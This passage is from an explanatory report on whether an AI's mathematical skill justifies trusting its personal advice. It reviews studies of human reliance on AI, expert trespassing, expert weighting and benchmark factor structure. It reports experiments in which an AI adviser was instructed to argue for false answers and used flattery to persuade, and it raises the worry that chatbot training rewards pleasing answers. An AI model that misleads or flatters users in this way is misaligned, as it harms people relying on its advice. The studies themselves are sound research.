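People sometimes rely on machines too little. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided it, even if they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. They called this algorithm aversion. Other researchers have found that people who had not seen an algorithm fail favored it, and they call this algorithm appreciation.

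Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, studied how reliance changes as people see results. They asked 1,511 people to predict how likely pairs of speed daters were to want a second date. Participants then saw an AI's prediction for each couple and could revise their own. The measure of trust was

weight of advice = (final prediction − first prediction) / (AI's prediction − first prediction).

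If someone starts at 40%, sees the AI predict 60% and moves to 50%, they have given the AI's advice a weight of 0.5. A weight above 1 means they went past the AI's prediction, and a negative weight means they moved away from it.

Showing participants what each couple had decided raised trust much more reliably than explaining how the AI worked. But it barely improved the participants' predictions, because it also led some people to adjust past the AI's prediction and others to go against it. When people adopted the AI's advice and then learned that their own first guess had been closer, they trusted the AI less on later couples and often moved away from its predictions. One couple's decision is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, so some people were probably reacting to luck.

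Feedback may also correct distrust more easily than overtrust. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, had 80 students sort good products from faulty ones with an aid that was right either 90% or 70% of the time. They designed the task so that students working alone would do better than the 70% aid but worse than the 90% aid. Feedback after each decision made students rely more on the 90% aid, which they had been underusing, but did not stop them from using the 70% aid. However, every student had received feedback during training, so the study did not test people who had never seen the aid's record.

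These findings suggest that automation bias is most likely when people are busy and an aid's errors go unnoticed, while algorithm aversion usually follows errors they can see. Advice about a marriage rarely produces an error that anyone can attribute to the chatbot. People might still distrust such advice from the start because the question is personal, but they are less likely to lose trust through experience.

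### Four experiments with an AI that could be wrong every time

Jones and colleagues' experiments come closest to testing the third premise. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be at the same size. Participants then discussed five of the questions, for up to five minutes each, with an adviser instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong.

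The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. It was right every time, half the time or never. In the fifth it always argued against the participant's own answer, and the table shows how often people then switched to the AI's answer:

| Experiment | Correct answer shown after each conversation? | Average confidence before the fifth conversation | AI right four times | AI right twice | AI never right |
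|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | No | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (420 students) | Yes | 95% | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3 | No | 95% | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 4 (263 adults) | Yes | 90% | 90% | 55% | Not tested |

The figures for Experiments 3 and 4 leave out students who got only a one-line hint and adults who had a human adviser. In Experiment 3, the fifth question was one the student had already answered correctly and with great confidence, so everyone who switched gave up a right answer.

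In the first experiment, students learned from feedback to rely less on a bad adviser, but not to ignore it. Someone who is unsure may change their answer anyway, so Jones and colleagues estimated the chance of a switch as (1 − c)/2, where c is the person's confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. At 21% confidence, that chance is about 40%, but students who had just watched the AI get four questions wrong still switched 61% of the time. They rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, so their reliance had fallen less than their trust.

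Without feedback, the AI's record made no detectable difference. In the second experiment, an AI that had been wrong four times persuaded 89% of students, and one that had been right four times persuaded 90%. The first two experiments took place at different times, so Jones and colleagues randomly assigned feedback in the third and found the same pattern.

The students without feedback resisted many of the AI's false answers but had not learned to rely on it less by the fifth question, which is the best evidence for the third premise. When they disagreed with the AI during the first four conversations of Experiment 2, they adopted its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% if it was always wrong. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

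Prior confidence gave some protection against false advice. Across the four experiments, people who were 50% confident were about as easy to persuade of a false answer as of a true one. At 90% confidence, the AI was about 17 percentage points more successful when it argued for the true answer than for a false one. But 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People also tend to ask for advice when they are unsure, and so have less of this protection.

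The experiments are a limited guide to everyday advice because participants earned nothing for correct answers, met the adviser in a single session and discussed questions that had right answers. The AI also had instructions to mislead them, which ordinary chatbots usually don't have, so the results show how people respond to bad advice but not how often chatbots give it.

### Trust on the first question

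In the fourth experiment, people who disagreed with the AI in their first conversation adopted its answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% for a human adviser. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and "is lost rather than gained", which is slightly too strong. A perfect record raised the AI's success from 74% to 90% in a further comparison where it was equally likely to be right at the start and at the end.

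This early reliance could still come from trust that chatbots had earned elsewhere, perhaps by fixing people's code or doing their homework. In that case, the transfer happened before the experiment began. Or the AI's arguments may have persuaded people during the experiment, whatever they thought of AI beforehand.

The third experiment suggests that the arguments mattered more than the AI's reputation. Some students had no conversation and saw only a message from "The LLM Assistant" that gave an answer without reasons. If reputation were enough, this hint should have worked nearly as well as a conversation. On the first question where they disagreed with the AI, students who would later see the correct answer adopted the AI's answer about 30% of the time after a hint, compared with 61% to 74% after a conversation. The comparison isn't perfect, because the instructions called the hint's source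 "an experimental AI assistant", and students may think less of that than of ChatGPT.

Beliefs about whether the adviser was a person or an AI also seemed to matter little. People in the fourth experiment did not know which they were talking to. About half of those who talked to a person guessed that it was an AI, and they switched answers about as often as those who guessed correctly. They guessed after the conversations, so the adviser's performance could have influenced their guesses.

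People rely heavily on AI from the first question, so trust transferred from coding isn't needed to explain why they follow bad advice. Such trust also has less room to matter, because if 83% of people already switch to the AI's answer, a strong coding record can add at most 17 percentage points. But Jones and colleagues did not report what participants had used chatbots for, and some of the students who followed a bare hint may have done so because a chatbot had once fixed their code.

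### A persuasive argument as a sign of good advice

Someone who can't check advice can still judge how convincing it sounds, and AI systems are now very good at sounding convincing. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

An argument's persuasiveness is useful evidence only if true claims tend to get more persuasive arguments than false ones. In the final conversations of Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, human advisers succeeded 65% of the time when arguing for a true answer and 33% when arguing for a false one, while the AI succeeded 78% and 63% of the time, respectively. If advisers are equally likely to be right or wrong, a human adviser who has persuaded someone has about a 66% chance of being right (65/(65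 + 33)), compared with about 55% for an AI (78/(78 + 63)).

On these figures, finding an AI convincing is only slightly better than a coin toss as evidence that it is right. The experiment was too small to establish that humans and AI differ in this way. But in the first experiment, where students were unsure of their answers, the AI was no more persuasive when it argued for true claims (76%) than for false ones (82%). A real chatbot is right more than half the time on many subjects, so someone who follows it may do well. That would be due to its general accuracy, since how convincing a particular argument is adds little evidence that it is correct.

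The odds that the AI persuaded a participant were about 2.5 times as high when its opening message flattered them, although flattery has nothing to do with whether its claims were true. Jones and colleagues did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference. People who said they knew more about the subject were no harder to persuade, while people who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade.

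### Gans's bridge

A person deciding whether to follow a chatbot's advice needs to know how reliable it is on their own question, but they usually have only a general impression from test scores, the news or past use. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, shows mathematically how misleading that impression can be.

Gans compares an AI's abilities to a bridge. The pylons are tasks where it knows the answer, and between them the planks sag, more dangerously on longer spans. Suppose the bridge alternates between spans of 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres. But a person walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span they experience is

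0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

If a walker can safely cross spans averaging up to 6 metres, they will go ahead based on the engineer's average of 5, but the average they experience will be above their limit. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. Doubling the number of pylons cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres, which makes the bridge much safer, but 80% of the walker's distance is still on the longer spans.

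In the full model, tasks lie along a line. The AI has the correct answers at randomly scattered points, averaging λ per unit of length, and estimates the answers in between. The average gap between points is 1/λ, but a randomly chosen task falls in a gap that averages 2/λ, because longer gaps contain more tasks. Within a gap, the average squared error is one-sixth of the gap's length. A user should therefore expect an average squared error of 1/(3λ), twice the 1/(6λ) calculated from the average gap.

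This is a theoretical result, and it depends on how people measure the AI and how they use it. A test that sampled tasks in the same proportions as users do would give the correct figure. Users also choose their tasks, and a programmer who has learned what a chatbot does well can use it mostly for those tasks. Gans shows that someone who knows where an AI is reliable benefits from it even when it would be too unreliable to use blindly.

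Most users have to learn where the pylons are by checking answers. In Gans's model, each check reveals the AI's error on a task, plus some noise. For a single task, the standard rule for combining a prior belief with a noisy measurement moves the belief towards the result of the check by a fraction

p / (p + s),

where p is the variance of the person's belief before the check and s is the variance of the noise. Running a program gives a fairly clear result, so s is small and the belief moves most of the way. If p is 1 and s is 99, it moves only 1% of the way. How a marriage looks five years later is a check of this kind, because so much besides the chatbot's advice affected it. If no check ever comes, the belief doesn't move at all.

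Users can also learn how well a chatbot does one task by checking its work on similar ones. A programmer who has only checked the chatbot's code may therefore judge its marriage advice by how similar they think the two tasks are. If they overestimate the similarity, they will have no later check on the advice to help them correct the mistake.

Hidden results can also make people too cautious. Gans points out that users may not notice when an AI improves at tasks they have learned not to give it. Someone who once got terrible advice about a quarrel might never ask again, and so never find out that a newer model would have helped.

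## Experts outside their field and how a layperson can judge an adviser

Long before chatbots, people had to decide whether someone brilliant in one subject was worth listening to on another. The chemist Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for his campaign against atomic weapons. He later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. Medical researchers tested the doses and concluded that they had no such benefits. Pauling accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless science, and makers of vitamin C tablets paid for his campaign to promote the vitamin.

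The philosopher Ballantyne (2018) uses Pauling as a leading example in *Epistemic Trespassing*. Ballantyne defines an expert as someone with enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence. A trespasser is an expert in one field who passes judgment in another while lacking its evidence, its skills or both. Pauling knew a great deal about molecules, but judging whether a vitamin helps patients takes evidence from clinical trials and the skill to interpret it.

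### Why outsiders should be less sure

Many questions belong to several fields at once. Geologists and climatologists, for example, have as much to contribute on what killed the dinosaurs as palaeontologists do. Ballantyne argues that an expert who holds a confident view on such a question should reason in four steps:

1. The question belongs partly to another field.
2. That field has relevant evidence or skills that the expert lacks.
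3. Leaving them out is not a reliable way to reach an answer.
4. The expert therefore has a reason to be less confident, unless they can show that the gap doesn't matter.

This reason concerns how the expert reached the answer, so it applies even if the answer is true. Ballantyne does not specify how much confidence should fall, and does not object to experts who explore another field without drawing firm conclusions.

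The third step is the most doubtful. Ballantyne considers a mechanic who has two reliable tests for an engine fault, one quick and one slow. After running the quick one, the mechanic can sensibly ignore the other. Ballantyne replies that trespassers differ because they know the question calls for more than their own field can offer. But the mechanic also knows that the second test is relevant, and can ignore it because the first is good enough alone. A trespasser may sometimes have grounds to think the same about what their own field offers.

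Ballantyne considers three defences that an expert who trespasses on another field might offer. The first is that the other field has nothing useful to add, as with astrology, but an outsider usually has to learn a good deal about a field before they can dismiss it. The second is that the outsider's own evidence settles the question, but then they need to explain why everyone else is still arguing. The third is that the outsider's skills carry over to the other field, which Ballantyne expects to be among the most common defences.

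Skills carry over between tasks that share an underlying structure. In one experiment, boys who had learned how water bends light adjusted their aim faster than other boys when researchers moved an underwater target to a new depth. But a small change of setting can prevent this. Brazilian children who did sums correctly while selling peanuts in the street could not solve similar problems on paper at school. People also apply skills to problems they don't fit. When researchers asked schoolchildren the age of a captain whose ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, about three quarters gave a number, although the question didn't contain enough information to answer it.

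Cases where the outsider's method does apply are harder for Ballantyne. Samuel Wineburg gave historians and final-year high school students a set of conflicting documents about the Battle of Lexington, the first fight of the American Revolution. Some of the historians had no training in American history. They still knew to ask who wrote each document and why, and they did better than the students, though not as well as the specialists. These outsiders had good reason to be less confident than a specialist, but a layperson choosing between their account and a student's should have taken theirs. How much an outsider's opinion is worth depends on who else is available, and late at night a person may have only a chatbot to ask.

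Mathematical skill transfers especially well to other fields. A mathematician needs no medical training to point out that a drug trial's percentages don't add up. An AI that is good at arithmetic can help someone thinking of leaving their spouse work out whether one salary will cover the rent, but it doesn't follow that the AI can tell them whether to leave.

Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers think. But they say a justified trespasser must also know how and to whom to defer. Pauling would fail this condition, since he dismissed the people who had run the studies. He is also easy to judge, because trials could test his claim. Ballantyne's examples are mostly notorious, so they don't show how often outsiders get things wrong.

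### Reasons to defer

Most people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer have never examined the evidence. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that such beliefs can still be rational. If one person has good reasons to believe something, and a second has good reasons to believe that the first does, then the second has good reasons to believe it too. Hardwig also argues that thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational, because an amateur's inquiry would be cruder than the expert's.

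Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years just collecting the data. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

The chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence. When experts accept an AI's proof, a layperson who can't follow it has good reason to think that the necessary work on that theorem has been done, but no reason to think that anyone has done the work needed to advise them on their marriage. Hardwig also allows a layperson to reject an expert for being biased or dishonest, and notes that these grounds matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test the argument themselves. A layperson who suspects that a chatbot's training rewards pleasing answers has this kind of reason to doubt its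 advice.

Hardwig thinks laypeople can identify only the more obvious quacks without help from other experts. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is more hopeful and lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use when two experts disagree:

| Evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| How well each expert answers the other's arguments | A practised debater can look better informed |
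| How many other experts agree | They may all be repeating one source |
| Credentials, and ratings by other experts | A whole field can share a bias |
| Each expert's interests | Both may have something to gain |
| Each expert's past record | A novice can seldom look it up |

Financial interests can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a review of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

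It is easy to overrate agreement between advisers. Suppose a person starts at even odds on whether leaving is best, and an adviser is twice as likely to say "leave" when it is as when it isn't. After hearing "leave", the person should put the odds that leaving is best at 2 to 1, or 67%. If a second, equally reliable adviser independently says the same, the odds double to 4 to 1, or 80%. But if the second adviser would go along with the first 90% of the time whether the first was right or wrong, their agreement adds nothing and the odds stay at 2 to 1. Agreement between two chatbots may likewise add little if both learned from much the same text.

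Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best evidence. Novices need experts because they can't judge the answers themselves, but some claims become easy to check later. Only an astronomer can work out in advance whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens. Someone who knows nothing about air conditioning can likewise see that a repair has worked, and after enough successes, luck is no longer a plausible explanation.

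A chatbot's record at fixing programs is this kind of evidence, and it supports trust in the chatbot's programming. But Goldman has in mind a record in the field where the novice needs help, and advice such as "you should leave him" may never become easy to check. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees that novices can't settle an expert dispute by studying the issue themselves, but challenges Goldman's alternative of assessing the experts.

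### When experience teaches anything

A track record is also useful only if the field has a skill that people can learn. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, known for studying errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, known for studying the skill of people such as firefighters, spent several years examining when to trust a professional's intuition. In 2009 they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable clues, and the person must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Nurses can learn to sense that a baby is falling ill because there are early signs and the illness soon becomes obvious. Stock pickers mostly can't learn which shares will rise, because prices already reflect public information.

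Feedback can be worse than none when an adviser helps cause the outcome that seems to prove them right. An early twentieth-century doctor was known for predicting which patients on the ward would develop typhoid, but he was infecting them by examining their tongues by hand without washing between patients. Personal advice can have a similar effect. If a chatbot encourages someone to suspect their spouse, and they start checking the spouse's phone, the marriage may well get worse, which can make the suspicion seem justified.

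Kahneman and Klein also found that professionals are usually skilled at only some parts of their work. Auditors may be good with unpaid invoices but poor at noticing signs of fraud. Psychotherapists get plenty of feedback on how a patient is doing this month but little on how they fare years later, so their confidence about the long term may be misplaced. Both the professionals and the people watching them find it hard to see where the skill stops.

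So the professionals a chatbot competes with are weaker than they may look. Across 136 comparisons, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, statistical formulas were more accurate than professionals' predictions in 63 and less accurate in only 8. But building such a formula requires many similar cases and a measurable outcome, which marriage advice lacks.

The political scientist Philip Tetlock found that highly educated experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. Kahneman and Klein attributed this to the task itself, pointing out that the twentieth century would have gone very differently, in ways nobody can know, if the eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

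Political forecasting can succeed at shorter range, though. Tetlock's team later won a five-year forecasting tournament on current events, run by an American intelligence research agency. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that the team picked a small group of "superforecasters" from more than 3,000 people by their performance. The participants were ordinary citizens, and the team didn't rely on credentials to find the best forecasters.

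### Test questions with known answers

Roger Cooke, a mathematician, has spent decades doing something similar for technical questions that no one can yet answer, such as how fast ice sheets will melt. His "classical model" is the best case for judging uncheckable answers by checkable ones. It works like this:

1. An analyst writes the real questions and about ten test questions from the same field. The experts don't know the test answers, but the analyst will.
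2. For each question, every expert gives a middle estimate, a low figure that the truth has only a 5% chance of falling below, and a high figure that it has only a 5% chance of exceeding.
3. The analyst scores each expert's accuracy by asking how probable results as bad as theirs would be if their stated chances were right.
4. The analyst also scores how informative the expert is, which rewards narrow ranges, and multiplies the two scores.
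5. Experts whose accuracy falls below a cut-off get no weight. The others count in proportion to their scores when the analyst combines their answers to the real questions.

For example, one of ten true answers should fall outside an expert's ranges on average. If three do, that could be bad luck, since an expert with accurate ranges would miss three or more about 7% of the time. Missing seven or more would happen about once in 110,000 times. (The full score also checks how many answers fall above and below the middle estimates.)

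Accuracy usually affects an expert's weight much more than informativeness, which rewards narrower estimates. Suppose one expert scores 0.4 for accuracy and 1.5 for informativeness, while another scores 0.01 and 3. Multiplying each expert's scores gives 0.6 and 0.03, so the first gets 95% of the weight. Experts need this scrutiny because fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate, as Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*.

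To see whether the weights work on new questions, researchers calculate them from 80% of the test questions and try them on the rest. With ten questions, they repeat this for all 45 ways of holding back two. Colson and Cooke found that weighted panels beat equally weighted ones in 26 of 33 studies. In a larger set, *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) found the same in 42 of 49 studies, which would happen by chance less than once in five million times. The weighted panels were slightly less accurate on the held-back questions, but their ranges were much narrower.

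Cooke and colleagues also shuffled answers at random among the experts on each panel. If differences between experts were due only to luck, the shuffled panels would have looked like the real ones, but they did not. Experts who do well on some questions in their field therefore tend to do well on others in it.

The evidence for weighting experts by their scores is limited. An early check by another researcher, Robert Clemen, favoured weighting in 9 of 14 studies, too few to rule out chance. For single best estimates, weighting seems to matter less than getting experts to state their uncertainty. A plain average of the experts' middle estimates was typically 1.65 times as far from the truth as the weighted answer, but it was also 1.46 times as far from the truth as an equally weighted combination of their full ranges. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require scoring the experts.

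More important, researchers rarely learn the answers to the real questions. The studies show that performance on test questions predicts performance on other test questions. How far that result extends to questions that can't be checked depends on how closely they resemble the test questions.

### Olympiad problems as test questions

In one study of food poisoning, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. Someone who estimates this well has shown knowledge relevant to food poisoning. Solving Olympiad problems could similarly show knowledge relevant to a question about mathematics, but not to one about marriage.

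Another difference is that a gold medal rewards correct proofs, while Cooke's method rewards people who know how uncertain they are. An adviser who is right 60% of the time and says so can be more useful than one who is right 70% of the time and always sounds sure. Cooke, writing about human experts in Resources magazine, says that good forecasting does not correlate with "citations, status, or blue ribbons", and a gold medal is an award of that kind.

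A researcher could write better test questions for relationship advice by asking a chatbot what share of couples in a new survey had reunited within a year of separating, and how many of those who stayed apart regretted it. The chatbot would give a low, middle and high estimate for each. The survey would have to be unpublished, because Cooke's method requires that the experts don't know the answers, and a chatbot may have seen any published figure in training. A good score would be a reason to trust the chatbot's account of how separations usually turn out. It wouldn't settle what this person should want from their life, because that question has no true value to score against.

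### Whether an AI can trespass

Unlike Ballantyne's trespassers, a chatbot has no obvious field to stray from, since developers train it on text from nearly every field. But Ballantyne defines expertise by evidence and skill, without requiring a degree or a department, so the definition can still be applied to a chatbot.

A chatbot has probably processed more published research on marriage than any counsellor has read. But it usually has only one spouse's account, so it has less evidence about the particular marriage than a counsellor who sees the couple together. Training on a field's texts also doesn't guarantee the skill to apply them to a case. A confident verdict that someone should leave would therefore have the same fault as Pauling's claims about vitamin C, despite the chatbot's training on relevant research. Success at mathematics would answer this objection only if there were reason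 to think that mathematics and marriage advice share an underlying structure.

Levy and Varley's condition suggests that a better reply would refer the question about the house to a solicitor and treat the views of people who know the couple as serious evidence. Researchers could test chatbots for this without knowing whether a given couple should divorce.

The user can also be at fault. On Hardwig's account, deferring to an adviser is rational only for someone who has good reasons to think the adviser has good reasons. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to leave their spouse, and it sets out the considerations on both sides and clearly warns that one spouse's story is not enough to go on. If the user leaves anyway because the same chatbot fixed their code that morning, the mistake is the user's, and the chatbot has not trespassed.

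## Whether skill in one field predicts skill in another

AI models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so people have some reason to expect good advice from a model that is very good at mathematics. The fourth premise is that the advice is less reliable than people believe. To defend it, critics need to do more than point out that advising someone about a marriage is different from proving a theorem. They need to show either that mathematical skill predicts good advice less well than people think, or that even the best model's advice is not good enough.

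### One factor behind many tests

People with strong verbal skills also tend to have good memories and to be good at spatial puzzles. Psychologists use a method called factor analysis to see whether a single underlying dimension could account for such patterns, and researchers now apply it to AI:

1. They make a table with a row for each model and a column for each test.
2. They calculate the correlation between every pair of tests.
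3. Software estimates a hidden score for each model, called the factor, and a loading for each test, which measures how closely that test follows the factor. If the tests have only this factor in common, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72.
4. The researchers check whether one factor is enough, often by comparing the result with random data.

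The average of a factor's squared loadings is the share of the variation in scores that the factor accounts for. When one factor accounts for much of the variation, researchers call it a general capability factor.

Early studies disagreed about whether AI has a single general ability. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and predicting text. Reasoning correlated at 0.51 with comprehension but only 0.22 with predicting text. Models trained to follow instructions were better at reasoning and worse at predicting text, so a change that improves one ability may harm another. But 29 models is a small sample for this method, and the three factors fitted the data poorly.

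Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analyzed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, and the average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores, compared with 40% to 50% in people. The test with the highest loading on this factor, 0.96, was a set of questions on statistics, algebra and econometrics.

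Scores on that mathematics test had a correlation of 0.86 with scores on health questions, and 0.84 with scores on law, business ethics and philosophy. A model's mathematics score alone therefore predicted its health score quite well. With a different mathematics test, made up of elementary problems, the correlations were only 0.59 and 0.55.

Later work found much the same pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on 10 tests. Epoch AI sorted its tests into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. It found a median correlation of 0.68 between tests from different categories, not far below the 0.79 between tests from the same category.

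These figures support a good argument for trusting advice from a model that is skilled at mathematics. Models seem to differ mainly in one general ability, which mathematics tests measure very well. Good advice seems to need that ability too, because an adviser has to follow a long and messy story, notice what the person has left out, and work out where each choice might lead.

### Better than other models, or good enough to follow

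Suppose researchers could score advice as they score mathematics, and that the correlation between the two skills across models is r. If a model is z standard deviations above average at mathematics (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average), the best estimate is that it is

r × z

standard deviations above average at advice. Take a model that is 3 standard deviations above average at mathematics, which puts it ahead of about 99.9% of models. If r is 0.8, it should be 2.4 above average at advice, ahead of about 99%. If r is 0.3, it should be 0.9 above average, ahead of about 82%.

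Even a weak correlation makes the model that excels at mathematics a better choice than a model picked at random. But if the correlation is 0.3, that model still has about a 17% chance of being worse than average at advice, compared with almost zero if the correlation is 0.8.

However, a model can be better than nearly all others and still not be good enough to follow. Suppose that models' rates of sound advice have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The star's expected rate then depends on the average model's rate:

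| Average model's rate of sound advice | Star's expected rate if r = 0.8 | Star's expected rate if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 64.5% |
| 80% | 92% | 84.5% |

Suppose someone wants at least 80% of the advice they follow to be sound. They should follow a model that excels at mathematics if 80% of the average model's advice is sound, but not if only 60% is. The correlation between skill at mathematics and skill at giving advice doesn't change either decision. Both depend on how good the average model's advice is, which can't be learned from a mathematics score.

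*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) makes a related point about scores based on how often a model beats others. If a model's chance of outscoring a rival on a mathematics test rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88%, it has not necessarily gained two equal amounts of mathematical ability, because the percentages can only be used to predict its chance of winning.

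r also depends on which models people compare. Epoch AI warns that a wide spread of release dates raises its correlations. One of its tests covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and nearly any test would rank the newer of those two higher. Someone choosing between today's leading chatbots faces much smaller differences. If r is 0.8 across all models, and the leading ones vary only a quarter as much in mathematics, r among the leading models falls to about 0.32.

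A given difference in mathematical skill still goes with as large a difference in skill at advice as before. But the leading models are so close in mathematics that other differences mostly determine which gives the best advice. A higher mathematics score is therefore stronger evidence of better advice when comparing this year's chatbot with one from 2023 than when comparing it with its current rivals.

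### Why the scores rise together

Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which puts models and tests on one scale. The basic formula is

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%.

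This one number predicts most test scores well, but it leaves some variation unexplained. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) found that the largest component accounts for about half the variation, and that the second is barely distinguishable from noise. Models that score high on the second component are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but worse at vision and the hardest mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

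Epoch AI considers two explanations for the common component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on everything, so raising it improves the model at every task. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers work on them all at once. Test scores would look similar in either world. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

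If an AI's abilities depend on what its developer has worked on, a famous proof by the AI is mainly a sign that the developer has money and talented staff. It predicts good advice only if the developer has also worked hard on advice, which is difficult without an automatic way to check the answers.

Model size is another possible explanation. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for size, since larger models do better at nearly everything. When Kearns fitted a statistical model that treats size as a separate influence on abilities, the dominant factor disappeared.

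The reason a model is good at mathematics therefore affects what people should expect of its advice. A model that is better at mathematics because it is larger is probably better at many other things too. If it is better because its developer gave it extra practice at mathematics, as Google did with its olympiad model, its advice will improve only if that practice also helps outside mathematics.

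Epoch AI also publishes a separate index for mathematics. A model that scores 160 for mathematics and 155 overall is better at mathematics than at other things. But Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the mathematics index is scaled to rise at the same pace as the general one, so it can't show whether AI as a whole has improved faster at mathematics than at other tasks.

### Training on mathematics alone

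Experiments that train a model only on mathematics can test whether the gains carry over to other subjects. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, first tested more than 20 publicly available models tuned for reasoning. For most of the models that did well at mathematics, the gains had not carried over.

Huan and colleagues then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems in different ways. One copy imitated worked solutions from a larger model. Another practised by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. These are the average scores on four tests of each kind:

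| Tests | Before training | After imitation | After practice with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 28 | 50 | 54 |
| Other reasoning, such as code, science and planning | 30 | 45 | 51 |
| Conversation, instructions, common sense and factual accuracy | 46 | 21 | 53 |

Both methods improved the model's mathematics and other reasoning. On the everyday tests in the last row, imitation greatly lowered scores, while practice with rewards raised them. Since the model trained only on mathematics problems, the gains are good evidence that training on mathematics can improve other abilities.

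However, most of the improvement on everyday tests came from a single test of answering questions in conversation, where the score rose from 10 to 28. Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the average percentage gain on other tests by the average percentage gain in mathematics. The result is 29% for the everyday tests, but it would be about 5% without the conversation test.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each. They trained some copies on mathematics, checking the answers automatically, and others on chat, scoring the replies with a model trained to predict human preferences. An AI judge then compared the copies' replies to open-ended requests, which are closer to advice, with those of another system.

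Mathematics practice raised the model's score on one such comparison from 4.3% to 29.9%. Chat practice raised it to 61.2%, and the chat-trained copy nearly matched the mathematics-trained one on a standard mathematics test (79.2% against 79.8%). Across all eight ways of training the model, mathematics scores stayed between 77.6% and 81.0%, while scores on open-ended requests ranged from 29.9% to 61.2%. The mathematics scores were therefore almost useless for judging how well each copy handled open-ended requests.

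Training on more questions with known answers didn't close the gap either. Another model, trained on 46 times as many, scored only 30.3% on open-ended requests. Even the improvement from mathematics training may partly come from the model learning to give proper answers at all, since the starting model had mainly learned to continue text.

Both experiments used models far smaller than today's leading chatbots, which developers train on many subjects at once. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) reports that training on a single subject affected performance in other subjects in markedly different ways depending on the subject chosen, so results for mathematics may not hold for code.

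### Forecasting as judgment with a score

Forecasting is a useful test of transfer because it takes judgment about messy events, and the forecasts can later be checked against what happened. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, and that no AI had won the forecasting contest, which is open to people and machines, before.

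*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points.

That is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is good only at tasks with formal rules. It also suggests that chatbots could help with parts of personal advice, such as estimating how likely a couple is to reunite after a trial separation.

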